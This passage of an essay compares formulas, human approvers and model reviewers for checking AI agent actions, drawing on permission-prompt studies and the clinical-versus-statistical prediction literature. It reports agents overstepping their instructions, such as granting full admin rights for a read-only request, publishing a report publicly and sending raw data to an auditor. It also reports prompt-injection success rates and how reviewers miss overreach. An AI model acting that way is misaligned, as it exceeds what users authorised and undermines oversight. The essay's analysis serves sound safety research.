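Yang and colleagues also compared the scores with expert ratings of 500 scenarios and found a rank correlation of 0.982. A much simpler baseline, likelihood times impact, reached 0.964 and was slightly closer to the experts' ratings on average, though the full formula was better at putting scenarios into the right category. Most of the agreement therefore comes from likelihood and impact, and the extra factors help mainly near the thresholds between categories. A small trained classifier estimates the likelihood of a violation, or a language model does in the roughly 3.5% of cases where the classifier's confidence is low. The formula is public and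 anyone can repeat the multiplication, but the likelihood is a model's judgement of the case rather than a recorded attribute.

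## What case-by-case judgement is and how well reviewers do it

In *case-by-case judgement*, a reviewer assesses one action as a whole and gives a verdict, with no preset formula or rule for deriving it from the action's features. GuardianAgent's estimate of likelihood, by contrast, is used within a formula.

Reviewers who judge case by case can still have written guidance, sometimes a lot of it. But two of them can agree on every recorded fact about an action and still disagree on whether to approve it, without either having broken the guidance. If they used a score, they would get the same result unless one of them added wrongly.

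"Review" can mean at least four activities. A specialist, such as the engineer who approves fixes at Dayos, has time, can open the logs and can ask the colleague who filed the ticket. A developer using a coding agent sees a prompt with a command in it, usually in the middle of other work, and answers within seconds. A panel discusses a proposal together, and each member may know of a danger that the others don't. A model reviewer reads the proposed action and part of the conversation, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Results for one kind of review are weak evidence about the others. Most of the recent figures concern users at prompts and model reviewers, presumably because software logs thousands of their decisions.

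### Purpose, history and fit

A good reviewer can use an action's purpose, the steps that led to it, and how well it fits what someone asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an action that did not fit the request. Someone at the company asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and a model reviewer stopped it.

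If billing data counts as confidential, the example score for this grant is 10 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 60, so the system refuses it. The score is also 60 when the user does want to appoint a new administrator for the billing account, because the recorded attributes are the same and the two cases differ only in the user's request.

Purpose matters in another of Anthropic's cases. When an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, its fallback was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This would have made the report available, but not to the people the user intended.

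*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right decision depends on what the agent did earlier. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. If the company's software labels new files as internal, the example score is 30 whether the file holds totals or raw rows. In either case the request goes to an approver, who has to know what happened several steps earlier.

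A designer can try to put these considerations into a score. Kurtz and Krawiecka's proposal, for instance, includes a component for how well a request fits the agent's task. But a person or a model still has to judge that fit before assigning it a number.

To find out how much the extra information helps, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

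| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

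Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that step runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The study had twenty people per interface and no preregistered analysis, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it is exploratory.

The information also takes time to read. At a hundred prompts a day, the short description takes about 27 minutes and the version with the full log takes 64. Even with the best interface, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half of all requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests are far rarer in ordinary work, so people have less reason to stay alert.

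### When intuition becomes skilled

A reviewer who answers a prompt in a few seconds is relying on intuition, not step-by-step reasoning, so it matters whether her intuition is good.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of fire crews, who made good decisions fast, usually by thinking of a single plausible option and running through it in their heads, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, spent much of his career on the errors of intuitive judgement. Early on, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he had come to know each of them. He still felt this after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

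Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back an answer from memory. This works under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

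In one of their examples, some nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, a trader who forecasts the price of a single stock fails the first condition, however long her career, because the price already reflects any public information that would have served as a cue.

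People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his hunches kept coming true.

Two more of their conclusions are relevant to approvals. People can't tell their good intuitions from their bad ones by how confident they feel, and skill is often uneven within one profession. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

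For panels, Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's *premortem* method. The team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator collects the reasons from each member, starting with the leader. This is meant to bring out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. A premortem makes sense before a database migration, which a team can discuss once, but not for each of the 500 small steps that an agent may propose in a day.

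### What an approver gets to learn

Someone who approves agent actions partly meets the first condition. A command that deletes a folder does so every time, and a confidential file on its way to an unknown address is a valid warning sign. But reviewers can use these cues only if they appear on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* traces 105 of 290 reports of file damage partly to user review. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

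The second condition is the bigger problem. She finds out immediately when she wrongly refuses something, because the agent stops and the work doesn't get done, but she usually hears nothing when she wrongly approves something. If a customer list goes to the wrong address, someone in another department may discover the mistake months later, or nobody may ever discover it.

Suppose she approves all 100 prompts she sees each day. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and one in four dangerous approvals does harm that she notices and can trace back to the prompt, she gets one useful lesson every 40 working days. The other 3,999 approvals in that period seem to confirm that approving is fine, so, like the physician's hunches, they make her more confident but no more skilled.

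A specialist gets better feedback, but not on every part of the job. When the Dayos engineer approves a fix for a failed connection, she soon sees whether the connection works again. But she may never learn whether the fix also left an account with too much access, so her record of successful repairs is weak evidence that she is good at spotting security problems.

An organisation could supply the missing feedback itself by inserting mock dangerous requests and telling reviewers immediately when they approve one. Anthropic has inserted such requests, but to test people rather than train them.

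### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a model reviewer called *auto mode* would replace approval prompts as the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and it published a test of human approvers in support. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

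The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

In this test, people caught few of the commands that the model missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked.

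Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Still, the obvious explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

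There are good reasons to discount the 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and had just decided to make it the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. A developer with a year of work in a folder would probably check commands more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated also tend to be more careful. A tester could also have scored perfectly by refusing every prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

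Data from real sessions provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

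An independently funded and preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of human reviewers. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required eleven of these. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

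These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the data, the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the prompts were overreach. The two studies also count different things as mistakes. In Yan's, 30 of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly dangerous, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. So participants were distinguishing between milder and worse overreach, which the average of 59.6% does not show.

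People also seem to want to review actions themselves. Yan let another group write rules in advance, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them.

### Why people reject plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most prompts are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it. The inserted commands are therefore much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate is.

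The 97% is more informative because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People therefore behave very differently in the same interface depending on what they are asked.

A plan ought to be easier to review than a prompt. It comes up far less often, describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve, and arrives before the work starts, when changing course takes little work. The user also has expertise here, because she knows what she wanted. If she approves a bad plan, she will probably see the wrong result the same day, so plans come closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions than single commands do.

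The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not whether they notice dangers. Many of the rejections may be about taste, for example when a user wants a smaller change or a different method. To find out whether people notice dangers, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with a dangerous step in a plan.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee good steps. Any sensible person would approve the plan "Set up read-only access to billing", but the problem was the role the agent picked to carry it out. Human judgement looks most useful for deciding what an agent should do, which leaves the individual steps to some other check.

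*Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* describes some software practitioners who set constraints in advance, some who follow the agent as it works and some who review the result afterwards. How closely they oversee the agent depends on factors such as risk, trust and time pressure. The paper also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that infers what users want from their approvals could therefore be learning mostly from approvals they gave because they were tired. Users have made the same mistake when writing their own rules. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

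### Model reviewers

A model reviewer applies written guidance and doesn't tire. In the test with 1,053 commands, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session had lasted.

In Anthropic's description of auto mode, harmless operations such as reading and searching files skip review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Its guidance contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. The guidance also lists exceptions and explains what counts as permission. For instance, it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. The reviewer first answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it looks at the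 same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second pass cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The company accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, the same trade-off a designer makes when setting the threshold of a score. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

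Even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them when danger is rare. Write *d* for the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*].

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With *m* = 0.17 and *f* = 0.004, only about 0.17 of blocks, or one in six, are correct. If every block went to the user, she would see that most of the blocked actions were harmless, and approving would soon become a habit again. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and turns to the user.

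Yan's study shows that people with the final decision can approve overreach even when a model reviewer has picked it out for them to check. For a third group of participants, the model passed on only 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who had to check every action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or done earlier as consent to the action. So the model did well on the properties that a table could also record, and worst on whether the action fit what the user had authorised, which is where judgement is supposed to have the advantage.

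*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, a 2025 paper by Tang, Li and colleagues, found a related gap. The models it tested answered correctly more than 98% of the time when asked in general terms whether an action was risky. When shown a full record of an agent taking that action, they recognised the risk in 78.2% of cases on average. When they were the agents, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases. A separate checker built from the same model raised the share of safe actions considerably, for example from 18.3% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now well out of date, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but the results support having a separate model review actions instead of trusting the agent to check itself.

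OpenAI's reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee security and describe the approach as giving up determinism for expressivity.

All these error rates for auto mode and for OpenAI's reviewer come from the companies that built them. Independent tests are scarcer and show worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations scenarios and measured a miss rate of 81.0%. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's figure. A miss rate depends on the cases as much as on the reviewer, so a company whose agents mostly get vague instructions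 should expect a rate above 17%.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested how well agents resist hostile instructions hidden in what they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than auto mode's reviewer. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

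A model reviewer's verdict doesn't come from a formula that people can check. With the example score, anyone can redo the addition and see why an action needs approval. Auto mode and OpenAI's reviewer do give reasons when they refuse an action, but those reasons are also model-generated text, and nobody can recompute the verdict from them. An investigator can change a detail and rerun the case to see whether the verdict changes, but it may change between runs even when the details stay the same.

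Feedback is a problem for model reviewers too. They don't learn from each approval, so their developers have to collect mistakes and change the guidance or the information the model receives. The set of 52 actions is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it. Developers therefore have few mistakes to learn from, just like the person at the prompt, though they can pool cases from thousands of users.

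The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)* lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283, so a model now approves routine actions for many developers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes more sense if it means review by an engineer who knows the system, has the logs open and can take an hour over one change, rather than the kind of reviewing that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested a reviewer like that.

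## Whether formulas or experts predict harm better

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, mostly for predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or how well an applicant will do a job. They call a prediction *clinical* if an expert combines the information in her head, and *statistical* (or mechanical) if a formula combines it. The formula can use the same information as the expert, including an interviewer's impressions if somebody records them as ratings.

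These studies measure *validity*, usually as the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For an action score, validity would be how strongly higher ratings go with greater actual harm.

### What the comparisons found

One of the earliest formulas looks a lot like an action score. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 released offenders. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable, without weighting them. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much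 worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (Meehl had scored one study for the experts, but a critic showed the next year that its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) In several studies the experts also had more information than the formula used. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after an interview, using personality and interest tests and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and the high-school record, predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

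Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 of them in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, which Grove and Meehl summarise. The studies covered medical diagnosis, violence, bankruptcy, success in training and much else. A study counted for one side only if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had no obvious feature in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference.

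Nearly half of the studies were therefore ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because it usually costs less. The same argument applies to agents, provided their actions are frequent and similar. Grove and Meehl also left out some comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict the hard cases and the formula could not. This makes the comparison fair, but a reviewer of agent actions often can decline, by asking the user what she meant. The research doesn't measure the value of that option.

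Other reviews found advantages of different sizes. Across 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate than clinical judgement. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 separate samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlations.

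| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula, but the formula's predictions had higher raw correlations with the outcomes in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. Raw correlations overstate a formula's accuracy when its weights were fitted to data from the same people it predicts. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

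The evidence is less clear for medical diagnosis. In the few direct comparisons, diagnostic prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement. The two mostly differ in how much evidence is needed to count a patient as ill, so one misses fewer sick patients and the other clears more healthy ones. This is again a choice of threshold, and a formula's greater consistency doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

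### Why rough weights are often good enough

The formulas in many of these studies used weights fitted to past outcomes, which hardly anyone has for agent actions. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights matter less than one would expect. He called a weighted sum *improper* if its weights are not the best available, for instance because somebody guessed them or set them all equal. In one test, he fixed only the direction of each attribute's weight (better test scores predict better grades), drew its size at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set.

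| Prediction | Experts | Formula fitted to the experts' ratings | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
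| Value of shapes, by an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average expert in all five cases, and random weights beat the expert in four and tied in the fifth. (The 0.19 for faculty ratings is unreliable, since only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings from the admissions committee.) Equal weights also beat fitted ones on new cases in three of the four comparisons. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, and Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases per attribute to do better than equal weights.

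A small calculation shows why. Take two attributes of an action, X for data sensitivity and Y for the type of action, both on the same scale and with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The correlation between two weighted sums, *a*X + *b*Y and *c*X + *d*Y, is

[*ac* + *bd* + *ρ*(*ad* + *bc*)] / √[(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*)(*c*² + *d*² + 2*ρcd*)].

Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and the best formula for harm, 2X + Y, has a correlation of 0.50 with actual harm. The table compares this formula with two inferior ones and with an expert who uses the right weights but deviates randomly from her own formula, so that her ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with it.

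| Rating | Correlation with the best formula | Correlation with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best formula, 2X + Y | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights, X + Y | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Weights the wrong way round, X + 2Y | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Expert with the right weights, applied unevenly | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The expert predicts harm less accurately than the designer who got the weights backwards, even though she knows more about it. The two attributes tend to rise together, so an action that ranks high under one set of weights usually ranks high under another. The expert's deviations are unrelated to harm, so they only make her predictions less accurate.

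This is compatible with the earlier finding that doubling the weight on S reorders the example actions. If the example score counts S double, and the total is rescaled to keep its maximum at 90, the new score has a correlation of 0.94 with the old one across the 64 combinations, and 53 of them get the same treatment as before. The other 11 are treated differently. Reading a confidential file, for example, would now need approval. An agent that mostly takes actions among those 11 would therefore usually be treated differently, despite the high overall agreement.

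Dawes adds that the attributes must be *standardised*, or put on scales with the same average and spread, before they are added. Otherwise, a test score that runs from 500 to 800 would far outweigh a grade average that runs from 3.0 to 4.0. The bank formula in which 60 harmless read-only tools outweighed an agent's potential impact failed in much the same way. Grove and Meehl report that plain sums of raw scores seem to predict less well than weighted formulas.

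### A formula fitted to the expert

If experts lose accuracy mainly through inconsistency, a formula that copies an expert's usual weights should be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated, from personality test results, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to the psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31.

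The gain is small, but his equation explains where it comes from:

expert's validity = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²).

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely the expert's formula agrees with that sum, and *Rₛ* is how closely she follows her own formula. *C* measures whether her departures from the formula contain any insight. With Goldberg's averages, the first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum matches her validity to within rounding. A formula fitted to her ratings is perfectly consistent, so replacing her with it raises *Rₛ* to 1 and the first part by 0.07, to 0.31. The second part falls by 0.05, to zero, because the formula has none of her insights.

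So the method works when an expert's inconsistency lowers her accuracy more than her special insights raise it. Kuncel and colleagues cite research finding that *C* is typically zero or very small. But Goldberg found an exception that is relevant to panels of reviewers. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average reached 0.35 and a formula fitted to it reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so there was little left for the formula to remove.

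In a 1976 study, bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, against 72% for the formulas fitted to their judgements, so the study initially seemed to be another exception. But when Goldberg converted the financial ratios to more suitable scales, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they were fitted to. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms.

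Expertise is still useful when a formula makes the final prediction, because experts can identify the features that matter even if they combine them poorly. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and then rated the severity of the disease. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that used their coded features did.

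### Carrying the result over to agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people, in settings where the recorded attributes were informative, somebody knew whether each one made the outcome more or less likely, the researchers could look up the outcomes, and the kinds of case changed little. Agent actions meet these conditions unevenly.

The studies are a reason for caution about the claim that a reviewer must do better because she knows more. The college counsellors had more information than the equation, but much of it had little to do with grades or repeated what the equation already contained. With agents, the facts missing from the score are sometimes the decisive ones. The report file, for example, scored 30 whether it held harmless totals or raw invoices. The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved far fewer unsafe requests once they could see such facts.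 Meehl accepted that a rare, decisive fact such as a broken leg can justify setting a formula aside. A score based only on the data class, the type of action and the privilege change therefore doesn't include the decisive facts for every action, though it may for password resets.

Action scores are best justified in the direction they give each attribute, meaning whether it raises or lowers the risk. Few people would dispute that restricted data is more dangerous to leak than public data, or that an irreversible step is worse than a reversible one. But the direction can reverse. Deleting customer records that the company should have destroyed last year is irreversible and involves restricted data, yet it reduces the harm a later leak could do. Similarly, a score that rises with every privilege change would delay the removal of a former employee's administrator rights. Designers can fix such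 cases by defining the attribute more narrowly, for example by counting only increases in privilege.

Rough weights are also less robust when attributes are negatively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero, so two designers who agree on whether each attribute raises or lowers risk could still produce unrelated rankings. Permissions may well create such a pattern. If a company gives agents read-only access to restricted data and lets them send or delete only ordinary files, then among the actions that reach the score, the mildest ones involve the most sensitive data. Dawes mentions the same problem among students whom a university has already admitted. A company can check for it using its logs, since the calculation doesn't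 require data on outcomes.

Agent actions most clearly fail the condition about outcomes. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that one in four of those does harm that somebody notices and traces back. Dawes's ratio would suggest collecting roughly 50 recorded harms for three attributes, which would take 200,000 actions, or 400 days for an agent that proposes 500 a day. Even then the record would be lopsided, because the company can't observe whether a refused action would have done harm. It can therefore discover that a threshold is too high much more easily than that it is too low.

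The published comparisons are also a weaker guide when harm is rare. In Goldberg's data 47% of the patients were psychotic, and half of the firms in the bankruptcy study failed. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a rule that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so the percentage of correct decisions is almost useless and a company has to count misses and false alarms separately. The Illinois psychiatrists, for example, were good at recognising the men who would succeed but poor at recognising the ones who would fail, a difference that an overall figure can hide. Inconsistency should still worsen a reviewer's decisions when danger is rare, but these studies can't show by how much.

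Kuncel and colleagues answer the complaint that formulas go out of date. They found no evidence in the hiring literature of jobs changing in a way that made a formula useless, and they note that the dimensions of a manager's performance have stayed much the same since the 1950s. A weighted sum also still works when the best weights change, as long as none of them switches between positive and negative. They argue that if circumstances did change that much, an expert could set new weights and the revised formula would still outperform her case-by-case judgement.

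That reply works for agents when the change is in how much an attribute matters, but not when a new tool does something that no attribute describes. The example score has no entry for starting other agents, so if an agent gains that ability, an engineer has to notice the gap before she can choose a weight. Broad attributes such as reversibility should stay useful longer than rules tied to particular commands, because a new tool's actions can still be classed as reversible or not. But somebody has to classify each new tool, which becomes a regular job when tools change every month.

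### Agreement with labels

When researchers lack data on outcomes, they usually compare a rating with a label, an answer that somebody decided in advance was correct. *AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) does this for a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. The program combines 170 rules with detectors for dangerous sequences whose steps look harmless alone, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it out. An agent's earlier actions can therefore become a recorded attribute, but only for sequences that somebody has thought of. Optionally, an AI model judges ambiguous cases.

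The rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios, but the expected risk level in only 73.7%. So in at least 64 scenarios they gave the right verdict on an action whose risk they had misjudged. This supports the earlier point that sorting actions is easier than measuring their risk. It also means that a company shouldn't use the risk levels for anything that needs more precision than the verdict, such as tracking total risk over time.

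Yang also reports 96.7% agreement on another 630 scenarios after patching the rules, but does not present this as a test on unseen cases. Four other rules, which recognise made-up web domains in the 300 scenarios, would have raised the 95.0% to 97.0%. Yang rightly leaves them out of the main figure, but they show how easily a set of rules can score better on a test without preventing harm any better. Patching rules after a failure is sensible, but the patched rules then have to be tested on new scenarios.

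High agreement with labels shows that the rules match their designer's view of what is dangerous, but not that this view is correct or that an engineer looking at the same 300 actions would have done worse. A better test would collect ratings of each action from a scoring formula, a model reviewer and an engineer, then run the action in a disposable copy of a real system and compare the ratings with the recorded damage. The copy would reveal deleted files and broken services, but somebody would still have to estimate the harm from disclosures, such as what an outsider might do with a leaked customer list.

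### An opinion applied consistently

None of the five agent scores described earlier has passed a test against actual harm, and many in-house scores have probably never been tested. A critic can fairly call such a score its designer's opinion, with arithmetic that makes it look like a measurement. One reply is that a reviewer's verdict is also an opinion. She forms it afresh each time, so the boredom, fatigue and distractions that Goldberg blames for experts' inconsistency affect it. Dawes proposes simple sums even for decisions where nobody can measure the outcome, provided people have some idea which attributes matter and in which direction.

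His main example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. The two sides had been arguing for and against particular bullets. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and arrived at three dimensions: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the researchers weighted the three equally, and found a bullet that was better than the current one on all three. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

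Nobody in that story checked whether fewer people were hurt, so it shows that a simple sum can settle a dispute, not that it predicts harm. The weights also mattered less than it seems. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Much of the benefit came from separating what people wanted from how each bullet performed. A company can do the same for agent actions before it argues about any numbers.

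The reply is also weak because Goldberg proposed his method for situations without outcomes, but could test it only where outcomes existed and assumed that the result would carry over. That assumption is reasonable for random error, since a tired reviewer is inconsistent whether or not anyone records the damage. But the method does not protect against a shared mistake. If the designer wrongly believes that sending data to a supplier is harmless, the score will repeat the mistake for every such message, while a group of reviewers might disagree enough for somebody to ask why. An untested score therefore deserves the most trust when its attributes clearly matter and it is uncontroversial whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and the least when the result depends on a close trade-off between two of them.

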